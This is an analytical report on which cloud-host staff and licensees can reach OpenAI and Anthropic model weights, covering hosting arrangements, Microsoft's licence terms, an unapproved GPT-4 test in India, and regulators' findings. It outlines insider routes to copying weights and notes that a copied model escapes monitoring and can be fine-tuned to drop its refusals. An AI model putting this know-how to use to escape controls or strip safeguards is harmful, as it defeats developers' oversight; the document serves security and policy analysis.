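# Cloud host staff and access to frontier AI model weights: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic

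## What a host can reach when it runs another company's model

OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable AI models, and they do much of that work on computers owned by other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A company that rents out data centres and the software that manages them, as these three do through Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, is a host. Microsoft and Amazon are also investor-hosts, because Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and Amazon owns one in Anthropic. Both also sell their own AI products. Developers rent mostly because of cost. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud companies as go-betweens for AI regulation, explains that advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that the upfront expense often leads developers to use somebody else's.

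When a developer rents a host's machines, the operators who run, repair and update them work for the host. The developer did not hire them and cannot dismiss them. Contracts and company rules set the operators' authorised access, meaning what they are allowed to do. Their technical access is whatever their position makes possible, whether or not anyone permits it, and it depends on how the model runs on the machine.

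### Why running a model puts a readable copy on the machine

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cloud companies serve language models, puts current models at tens to hundreds of billions of weights. At two bytes each, 200 billion weights take up about 400 gigabytes, so a model that took a data centre to train can be copied onto one ordinary disk.

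A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Noor and colleagues, the chips have to load all of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for every token. The weights must therefore stay in fast memory for as long as the service runs. The file of weights travels from storage across the network to a server, then from the server's main memory to the chips. Largely because gigabytes of weights have to move, starting a model from cold can take tens of seconds to minutes, which is long enough to matter commercially.

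A developer can encrypt a model's weights file in storage and as it crosses the network. But apart from experimental schemes for calculating on encrypted numbers, chips calculate on unencrypted ones, so the file must be decrypted before they can use it. A popular service also needs many copies at once. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using models from various developers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists seven AWS regions, or clusters of data centres, to which a customer can confine a request. They are in Japan, Australia, Sweden, Ireland and the United States. Each region therefore presumably has a working copy of at least one Claude model and staff who maintain the machines.

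Someone who has a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without most of its controls. Users ordinarily reach a model only through the serving software, the program that loads the weights, takes in prompts and returns outputs, and most of the controls are there. On Azure, for example, Microsoft runs classifiers that check prompts and outputs in real time and a second system that looks for repeated abuse, and it can throttle or suspend a customer. A copy of the weights includes none of this. The developer can't monitor or log how the copy is used, recall it or patch it, and nobody can cut off the holder's access. The copy does keep the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because training put it into the weights, but the holder can weaken that tendency with further training.

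Heim and colleagues list helping to prevent weight theft as one of the security tasks of a compute provider, their term for a host. The host therefore helps protect the weights but is also a possible source of leaks, and the same may be true of some of its employees.

### Four kinds of access

When people say a host "has access to" a model, they may mean that someone there can copy the weights and take them away, run the model on the host's machines and send it prompts, or read customers' prompts and the outputs they get back. They may also mean that the host has a legal right, under a licence, to use the model for some purpose, such as building it into a product. Microsoft holds a licence of this kind from OpenAI.

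Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to draft letters to patients. At the host, a storage administrator can copy the weights, but she has no chips to run them on and does not see the letters. A release engineer can start the model on a test machine and type prompts into it, but his tools do not let him export the weights. An abuse reviewer reads two of the hospital's letters because a filter flagged them, but she cannot use or copy the model. A product manager has the right to put the model into an email program under a contract his employer signed last week, but his team does not have a password yet.

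Microsoft has real counterparts to the abuse reviewer. It states that authorised employees can read customers' prompts and outputs on Azure once its monitoring system has flagged them or found them to be part of a potentially abusive pattern. It also states that the models are stateless, meaning that they keep no prompts or outputs, so a thief with a copy of the weights would learn nothing about the hospital's letters. The reviewer likewise learns nothing about the weights. A promise about "customer data" is therefore separate from a promise about weights, and evidence for one gives little support to the other.

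### Host staff who might have technical access

The weights and the traffic each pass through the host's systems, and staff who work on those systems have a possible route to whatever passes through them. Having a possible route is not evidence that anyone has used it, and hosts have controls meant to close these routes off.

Data-centre technicians replace failed drives, boards and cables. If the host encrypts its storage, a drive removed from the rack holds only encrypted data. Main memory loses its contents soon after the power is cut. To get readable weights, a technician would have to tamper with a running machine, for instance by attaching a device that reads its memory, which takes skills unusual for the job.

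Hypervisor and firmware engineers do not need to enter the data centre to reach model weights. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical server into separate virtual machines, and firmware is the low-level code that starts and controls the hardware. In a conventional design, the hypervisor manages every virtual machine's memory, so its code can read that memory, including any model weights in it. A dishonest engineer would have to get altered code past colleagues and onto the servers.

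Engineers who work on the serving software have the closest access. Their program handles the decrypted weights and customers' prompts together, and an engineer who can deploy a new version could in principle make it copy either of them elsewhere. Either the host or the developer may employ these engineers, depending on the arrangement, and this affects the host's access more than anything else on this list.

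Support staff start with a customer's complaint. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic directs customers to AWS Support and asks them to give their account number and the identifier of the failed request. The identifier reveals neither the prompt nor the weights, so the risk depends on what else support staff can ask for. A detailed log may contain the text of a request, and a memory dump from a crashed server may contain part of the model.

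The people who administer encryption keys decide which software, and which colleagues, can decrypt a file. A thief needs both the key and the encrypted file, which storage administrators can access. A sensible host gives the two jobs to different people, so theft by this route takes either two people working together or one using the other's stolen credentials.

Executives can get a copy of the weights without a login by ordering an engineer to make one or by approving an exception to a rule. At a host that has invested in the model's developer, they may also have a commercial reason to want a copy. But someone with technical access has to carry out the order, and that person can refuse or report it.

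Confidential computing and attestation could together narrow several of these routes. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's owner during processing. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware that shows which software a machine is running. With both, a developer could release its decryption key only to a machine running software the developer had approved.

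### Who hosts whom in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their models through the same three clouds. The arrangements look similar to customers but differ a good deal in who runs the serving software.

| Service | Whose machines | Who operates the serving software |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure (Microsoft Foundry) | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
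| OpenAI models on Google Cloud (private preview) | Google | Unclear |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS; possibly others for workspaces created before 18 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Google | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Microsoft | Anthropic |
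| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | "Anthropic infrastructure"; owner of the machines unclear | Anthropic |

The rows cover only services sold to customers. The developers also train models and run their own apps on rented machines, so a host may hold copies of model weights that the table doesn't list.

Claude on Amazon gives the clearest comparison because AWS customers can buy the same models in two ways, through Bedrock or through Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the stack in Bedrock and is the processor of the prompts and outputs, while Anthropic does both for Claude Platform on AWS. AWS describes the same division of operating work. In Bedrock, then, usable weights sit on machines that AWS controls, in a service that AWS engineers run. Anthropic says its own staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs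 the models there. They therefore cannot check what happens to those copies of the weights, and Anthropic has to rely on AWS's system design and assurances.

In Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles only login checks, access control, billing and the underlying machines. Its serving engineers are no longer involved, but its technicians and its hypervisor and firmware engineers still are, because Anthropic runs the service on AWS infrastructure. Customers send requests to an AWS web address, where a gateway checks their identity and forwards a token to Anthropic, so prompts appear to pass through AWS software before reaching Anthropic.

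The companies' accounts of this service have not always matched. In June 2026 AWS described both companies as independent data processors and warned that requests might go to Anthropic's "primary cloud". By November Anthropic was saying that AWS processed only billing and identity metadata, and that work might happen outside AWS only for the older workspaces. The terms may have changed in between, or one company may have worded its account imprecisely.

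When the developer operates the software, the host's role is closer to renting out hardware. Heim and colleagues say that such a host ordinarily has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. They think this is probably enough to tell a training run from inference and to measure the computing power it used. Finer detail, such as which data a customer trained on, would require direct access to the customer's code and data. Their analysis leaves out services that offer ready-made models, so it fits Claude Platform on AWS much better than Bedrock. It also describes ordinary practice and doesn't establish how much a determined hypervisor engineer could extract.

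Google now offers the same two choices. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, announced an Anthropic-managed version in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* on 23 October, in addition to the existing Google-managed one. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* names Google as the operator of the older service. Inference for the newer one also runs on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, so Google's machines hold the weights in both versions.

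What Microsoft can reach depends on whose model it hosts. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, and states that the models do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates and that OpenAI cannot see the prompts. It does not quite say who operates the serving software, but there is no obvious candidate except Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options for Claude, one on Azure machines and one on Anthropic's infrastructure, with Anthropic operating both. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the inference on Azure and is the data processor. Because of this difference, Microsoft employees may review a suspicious prompt to an OpenAI model, while a suspicious prompt to Claude stays in storage on Azure for Anthropic to review.

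The Azure-hosted option covers only some of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Microsoft's users get the Fable and Mythos families from Anthropic's infrastructure, and Mythos is open only to approved customers. Bedrock and the Google-managed service both offer Mythos 5.1, so AWS and Google run serving software for models that Microsoft's machines do not hold, at least in this product.

Amazon began hosting OpenAI's models only recently. In June 2026, AWS announced in *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* that GPT-5.5 ran on Bedrock's own inference engine, and OpenAI describes the whole deployment path as AWS-managed. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) included Astra, its flagship, among the models developers can use on Bedrock. OpenAI once shared its weights with one host, its investor Microsoft, but they are now also on the machines of Amazon, which owns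 part of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the phrase "zero operator access" about Bedrock, but they apply it to different people. Anthropic means its own personnel, who cannot reach the infrastructure that serves Claude. OpenAI means AWS's operators, and writes that they have no technical mechanism to sign in to the computers beneath Mantle, the Bedrock system that serves the models, or to access customer data, including prompts and outputs. Neither definition mentions weights. The lack of a sign-in mechanism would presumably protect the weights too, but that is an inference from OpenAI's description of AWS's design. A stated exception for traffic allows AWS to move flagged content out of the protected environment and review it if it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image.

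The arrangement between OpenAI and Google is the least clear. Google announced it on 21 October 2026, and StartupCafe's *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026), a Romanian news report, says the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that Astra is among the first three models and that Google Cloud processes requests from developers who connect OpenAI's coding tools. This suggests that Google is the operator but doesn't establish it, because Anthropic's software also processes requests on Google's machines. Google plans to add confidential computing, so the first customers are using the preview without it.

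## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and also holds a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence authorises some of the technical access that Microsoft's employees have, so a Microsoft engineer who works on a copy of an OpenAI model may be doing what the contract allows.

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and that each investment included a technology deal. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft also got an exclusive licence in 2020 to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The companies announced the more recent terms in four short statements between January 2025 and April 2026. These statements summarise contracts, which may contain limits or permissions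 that the summaries omit.

### The terms from January 2025 to April 2026

In January 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had rights through 2030 to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. These rights were broader than a customer's because they covered the model and at least some of the technology around it, but the only purpose Microsoft named was use in its own products. It did not say whether it received the model's weights or whether its researchers could experiment on them.

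The agreement of October 2025 accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the converted company. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to its models and products now lasted through 2032 and included models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do anything a person can. Microsoft's first agreements had given it no interest in technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra. The new terms replaced that limit with a condition of "appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define.

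OpenAI then divided its IP into classes with different expiry dates. Microsoft's rights to research IP, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, would end before its rights to the rest.

| OpenAI technology | Research IP? | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential development methods | Yes | Through 2030, or until an expert panel verifies AGI, if that comes sooner |
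| Models meant only for internal use or research | Yes | The same |
| Other models and products | No | Through 2032 |
| Model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code | No | Kept; no separate date given |
| IP on data-centre hardware and software | No | Kept; no separate date given |
| Consumer hardware | Outside the licence | None |

Architecture is the plan of a model's layers. Inference code loads the weights and computes answers, and fine-tuning code trains a finished model further. Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights under OpenAI's list of exclusions. The list covers what OpenAI left out of the class of rights that expires early, and OpenAI stated that Microsoft keeps its rights to everything on it.

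It is less clear what rights Microsoft had to OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI counts models meant only for internal deployment or research as research IP, and then lists weights among the things that, "beyond that", research IP does not include. Most likely the weights of an internal model count as research IP and the exclusions apply only to other models, though the companies may have meant something narrower, such as the methods that went into an internal model. If the weights are included, Microsoft had a right, for a few years, to models that OpenAI had never put on sale. Those would be the most sensitive copies, because a developer's newest unreleased model may be more capable than anything its customers can use.

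The October terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, using OpenAI's IP. Any model it developed with that IP before OpenAI declared AGI would be "subject to compute thresholds", which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The thresholds are presumably ceilings on computing power, though OpenAI did not explain how they work. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's technology to build competing systems, as well as to put finished models into Copilot.

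On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day saying that their relationship had not changed and that Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access" to intellectual property across OpenAI's models and products (OpenAI, 2026). Azure also remained the only cloud for stateless APIs, through which outside software sends requests to a model. This included any such calls from the Amazon partnership, so Amazon's customers making them would have reached OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines.

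This arrangement lasted two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported the deal that replaced it on 27 April, in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in return for no longer paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from those it resold. Microsoft says its licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products still runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive.

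Losing exclusivity does not reduce the access of Microsoft's own staff. It allows OpenAI to license or supply other companies, so more people outside OpenAI may come to handle its weights. Microsoft did not mention research IP, weights or safety guardrails in the April announcement. Because the companies called the new deal an amendment, the October division between research IP and everything else presumably still applies. The new deal removed one link to AGI, as OpenAI's revenue-share payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. The companies did not announce any change to the date on which Microsoft's research rights end.

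### Does Microsoft hold the weights?

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself on its Azure service, so its machines must hold working copies of the weights. The October terms also suggest that OpenAI hands weights over, because a right to fine-tuning code is of little use without weights to tune. They are weaker evidence because a legal right to a technology does not show that anyone has delivered it.

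What Microsoft's employees can do with those copies is much less clear. In the four statements, the companies did not say how OpenAI delivers the models, where Microsoft stores the weights, or how many people have permission to handle them. OpenAI might deliver a model as a plain file, which a storage administrator could duplicate, or as an encrypted package that opens only on approved servers. Microsoft might keep the weights only where the Azure service needs them, or also on research machines where teams test new Copilot features. The companies also did not say whether a Microsoft team needs OpenAI's consent to fine-tune a model, or whether OpenAI receives a log of who has used one. The contracts may answer some of these questions, and staff of the US Federal Trade Commission have examined agreements of this kind.

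Microsoft's licence expires after 2032, but any copies of the weights would still work. Microsoft staff would have to find and delete every copy, including backups and fine-tuned versions, and OpenAI would need a way to check that they had. Neither company mentioned a procedure for this when it announced the terms.

### Nadella's account of Microsoft's access

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has come closest to claiming that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Nadella told a magazine that month, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," adding that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The American Bazaar cited the remarks in 2026, when he had to defend them in court.

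Taken literally, Nadella was saying that Microsoft could have kept running and improving the models by itself, which would require the weights, the code and people who understood both. But he had a reason to put it strongly. OpenAI looked as if it might fall apart, and he testified that he was trying to tell customers, as clearly as he could, that they could count on Microsoft. "Capability" is also a vague word, and he could have meant Microsoft's engineers and data centres as much as the weights or code.

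Nadella gave that testimony on 11 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuses its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping them. His lawyers questioned Nadella in some detail about what Microsoft had obtained, because they wanted to show that it had gained increasing control over OpenAI's technology.

Nadella explained the licence as a commercial precaution. Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", as GeekWire quoted him, and had become heavily dependent on OpenAI. He therefore wanted to secure access to the resulting IP while Microsoft kept building its own knowledge. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, and that Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" along with the licence.

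Microsoft also obtained a way to collect that know-how in person. Piedmont Exedra reports that it won the right to embed 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees, which would be 400 people if OpenAI had 4,000 employees. An embedded researcher who sits with OpenAI's developers might learn training methods that the technicians and engineers who maintain Azure would never come across, and might not need access to a server to do it. But the right to place people does not prove that Microsoft placed them, and an embedded lawyer or salesperson would learn much less. It is also unclear whether the right outlasted the renegotiations of 2025 and 2026.

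Waters (2026), in a report on the testimony, summarises Nadella's position as broad access to OpenAI's technology without operational control of the company. Musk's lawyers disputed the claim about control. Control matters less than access for the security of the weights, because a licensee can run a model without controlling the company that made it.

Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), a news report on Microsoft's securities filing of 28 October, says that Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to the end of September, almost 11 percent of its sales. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24 percent. These figures don't show who can open the weight files, but they are relevant to how Microsoft might want to use them.

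### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft appears to have used an OpenAI model at least once, in 2022, without an agreed check by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of the two companies. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its deployment in another product. It lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

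In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he had heard Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, he said, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

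Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this. He said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. His mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes dated from 2021, which leaves some doubt about which body was supposed to approve what in 2022. Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". This does not contradict Kokotajlo's statement, because the test could have moved to GPT-4 later.

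Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but later accounts support him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says the test went ahead without the joint committee's approval, and adds that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board about it. According to *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the test in May 2026, saying that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. The article appeared in Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, which is a weak source for court testimony.

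The most important support is that Microsoft reversed itself and confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian outlet Madhyamam. The article covers an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in the New Yorker in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Madhyamam places Microsoft's confirmation after the New Yorker article came out, but that date is less certain than the confirmation itself.

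The accounts differ on what people at OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leaders did not hear of the deployment at the time. But someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan in order to advise against it, and Hagey's account implies that Altman also knew at some point. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of the test informally after a board meeting.

According to these accounts, Microsoft staff ran an unreleased model on members of the public before the agreed safety review had taken place. This may not have broken Microsoft's licence. It is unclear whether the safety board's approval was a condition of the right to use GPT-4 or a separate promise between the partners. It is also unclear whether Bing's engineers had the weights. Microsoft's Bing team wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with them the previous summer, but "shared" could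 mean that they received a file or that they could connect to a copy running elsewhere.

### Why security against theft does not cover a licensed user

Most measures to protect weights guard against theft. They keep out people without permission, restrict copying, and raise an alarm when someone moves an unusually large file. The Bing team did not need to get around them, because Microsoft had a right to use OpenAI's technology. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board learned of the test through complaints about a strange chatbot, so any monitoring in place had not alerted it.

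Suppose a Microsoft team is building a tool for security testers and finds that an OpenAI model refuses too many of the testers' requests. The team obtains the weights through the proper internal channel, fine-tunes the model to stop refusing them, and runs the altered model on Microsoft's machines. Every login is genuine and the weights never leave the company. If the licence permits fine-tuning for products, nobody has stolen anything, and OpenAI may never learn that a version of its model exists with part of its safety training undone.

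Security against theft is still useful at a licensed host, because the licence belongs to Microsoft and does not authorise every employee. A technician who copies weights to sell them is stealing, just as he would be at OpenAI, and Microsoft's controls on its own Azure staff are meant to stop people like him. These controls do not prevent uses that Microsoft approves as a company, or that a manager wrongly believes it has approved. Encryption does not prevent them either, because an approved user gets the key.

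Microsoft's financial interest only partly fills the gap. Its 24 percent stake in OpenAI, and the $10 billion a quarter in revenue it gets from the company, give it a strong reason to stop a rival or a foreign government from stealing the weights. They also give it a reason to put a new model into its products quickly, which is roughly what it seems to have done in India.

Only enforceable licence terms can protect against misuse by a licensee. OpenAI could limit the number of Microsoft employees with access to the weights, list the permitted uses, and require logs that its own staff can read. It could also withhold the decryption key for each new model until the joint board approves the model. If OpenAI had withheld the key in 2022, and Microsoft had no other copy, the Bing team could not have run GPT-4 in India without the board's consent. Microsoft would have had good commercial reasons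 to refuse such a term, because it would have given OpenAI a veto over Microsoft's products. Nadella had sought access to the IP because he was already worried about depending on OpenAI.

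## What regulators found in the partnership contracts

Microsoft and OpenAI have published only summaries of their contracts, but two competition regulators have demanded the details. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They were investigating whether large cloud companies were gaining too much influence over AI developers, not who could copy a model's weights. Their findings are still relevant to weight access because a contract can authorise a host's employees to access a developer's models, methods and staff.

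### The FTC's compulsory orders

The FTC can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for all the partnership agreements, including side letters, and for papers written for senior managers about exclusivity and any privileged access one partner gave the other to its products. The companies supplied material until September 2024. FTC staff published the results in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

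None of the FTC's questions covered how a host stores a developer's weights or which employees can open them. If the agreements contain security terms, the FTC presumably received them, but its staff did not discuss any in the published version.

To protect trade secrets, staff blacked out names and figures and attributed most contract terms to "at least one" partnership or to "multiple" partnerships. They named companies mainly when press reports or the companies themselves had already made the information public.

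Two of the three partnerships involved Anthropic, so a term found in multiple partnerships must appear in at least one of Anthropic's, though that could be the one with Amazon or the one with Google. A term found in at least one partnership might appear only in the one between Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Access to models and methods

Staff found that multiple partnerships gave the host access to some of the developer's core technologies, by which they meant models, training methods and related source code. In certain cases the host also had a right to test or commercialise them. At least one of the two cloud hosts that invested in Anthropic therefore had contractual access to some of Anthropic's core technologies.

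Access to core technology could mean holding a developer's training code or, on a loose reading, only being allowed to send prompts to a finished model. Staff also wrote that hosts would get direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models. In a footnote, they defined specifications as descriptions and requirements for a piece of software, and gave as an example a document that OpenAI has published on its website. A model can't be run from such a document, so this statement doesn't show that hosts get weights.

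The regulators' staff did not mention weights in their published account of the contracts. Their closest reference was to "explicit model sharing agreements" as one way for development methods to pass from developer to host. Sharing a model could mean delivering its weights or giving the host an account on the developer's server.

The companies' internal documents reveal more about why the hosts wanted access. One host described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. An early document from one partnership listed possible collaborations, including insights into pretraining (the long first stage of training) and use of the partner's models for research. A host also wrote that waiting for its own models to mature risked missing the chance to develop the necessary IP, and that it could learn to refine such models more quickly from a partner. One of the five companies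 wrote about the risk of hosts "cloning" their partners' research.

These papers record plans and worries but don't show what anybody delivered. The FTC quoted only one host executive by name on the subject, Nadella, who claimed in a 2023 interview that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI.

### Embedded engineers and chip designers

At least one partnership provided for an exchange of employees, who could join teams at the other company, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One respondent called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about IP and technology. Microsoft's right to place employees at OpenAI, revealed at Musk's trial in 2026, fits this description. But the regulators' staff did not name the companies, and one of Anthropic's partnerships could contain a similar term.

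An embedded engineer gets authorised access to a project, which might include the code, the results of failed experiments or a test copy of a model. She can take what she learns back to the host, and at least one of the companies evidently intended this. In another document, a company expressed interest in having senior data scientists and engineers work with the partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning and model training. An engineer who did the fine-tuning directly would presumably need a way to load and alter the weights. The document shows that the company wanted this collaboration, but not who went or what they opened.

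FTC staff could name the companies that shared chip design work because the companies had advertised it. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design business, on future generations of Trainium, AWS's AI chip. OpenAI tested Microsoft's Maia chip with its own models and helped refine it.

Chip designers need to know what calculations a model performs, how large its layers are, and how much data moves between chips. For most of this work they should not need the trained weights, because random numbers in the same layout put a similar load on the hardware. Joint design could therefore reveal much of a model's architecture, which developers often keep secret, without giving chip designers the weights.

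### Performance data and model outputs

At least one host could see how many customers its partner's own API had and looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the partners to exchange financial and performance information. One company described developers' financial information as very sensitive. A host wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs.

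Hosts also gain information by selling other companies' models. At least one compared how often customers used its own models and those of outside developers, and used the comparison to make business decisions. A host that competes with those developers can see from usage counts which products are worth imitating, though it cannot use the counts to read prompts or copy weights.

The FTC's finding about model outputs is closer to the problem of model theft. At least one host had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to use them to train its own. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation, can give it some of the stronger model's abilities. Distillation doesn't require copying any weights, and it breaks no rule if the contract permits it.

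Staff did not say whether the outputs answered the host's own prompts or customers' prompts, so the finding does not show that a host used customers' traffic. They also did not report whether the host carried out the plan.

### Consultation, notice and release dates

At least one partnership allowed the host's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the host advance notice of important decisions. Rights like these let a host's senior staff learn of a new model before the public does, but don't by themselves give anyone a copy of it.

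A less prominent term in at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on the host's cloud equal to those it sold through its own service, so it could not release a new model by itself first. If the host operates the serving software, its machines must hold a working copy by launch day, and probably earlier so that engineers can test it. A developer that wanted to watch a new model for three months before letting it leave its own systems would also have to delay the release to its own customers.

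### Objections to the FTC study

FTC commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report, but two of them objected to part of it. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because the public deserved to understand how the partnerships worked. He dissented from section 5, on "areas to watch", which included the hosts' access to sensitive information. He considered the section speculation based on a quick study of three partnerships, and advised readers to skip it or read it with great scepticism.

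In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his concerns about section 5 but valued the detail about partnerships that had been largely opaque. She proposed that future work instead examine whether agreements between AI companies might lead to products that restrict free speech.

Their dissent matters little for the findings on access, which staff took from the companies' documents and mostly set out in section 4, from which neither commissioner dissented. It counts more against the suggestion that hosts could use a partner's information to build competing products. Staff themselves had disclaimed any formal legal or economic analysis and noted that their views were not necessarily the Commission's.

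In a blog post published with the study, FTC staff listed questions for future work, including how hosts share information between their AI development arms, investment divisions and cloud teams. The answer would matter a good deal for model weights. Suppose an AWS engineer can reach a copy of Claude's weights while maintaining Bedrock. Unless Amazon keeps its teams apart, the Amazon researchers building a rival model might learn things from the engineer that Anthropic never agreed to share.

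### What the CMA disclosed about named companies

The CMA names the companies in its decisions and leaves empty brackets where it deleted confidential terms at their request. It examined the partnerships under merger law, which lets it review deals that give one company influence over another. The lowest level of influence that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect another company's policy without controlling it.

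The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examines whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to control. The CMA opened the case in December 2023, after Altman's dismissal and return, because Microsoft might have played an important part in bringing him back. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI, particularly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft's computers.

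OpenAI changed its position during the case. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. It later described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The CMA deleted the names of the inputs.

The CMA described Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's IP as exclusive, except that OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and reserved certain IP, including IP related to AGI. The companies have since made the licence non-exclusive. The CMA also reported that OpenAI had a duty to disclose certain things to Microsoft, a duty the companies left out of their public summaries. Unlike a licence, which only permits Microsoft to use what it already has, this duty obliged OpenAI to hand something over. The CMA's sentence about what OpenAI had to disclose ends in empty brackets, so the duty may have covered weights,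 source code, research results or only written reports.

Microsoft had comparatively little formal say in running OpenAI. Earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint a director, but it never did, and it no longer had that right when the CMA made its decision. It also briefly had the right to appoint a non-voting board observer, which it gave up in July 2024. The FTC noted that one person had sat on both companies' boards for over three years.

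Amazon's terms with Anthropic look narrower. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic committed long term to offering its models on Bedrock and gave Amazon a non-exclusive license to use them in its services. Amazon said its developers and engineers could use the models via Bedrock.

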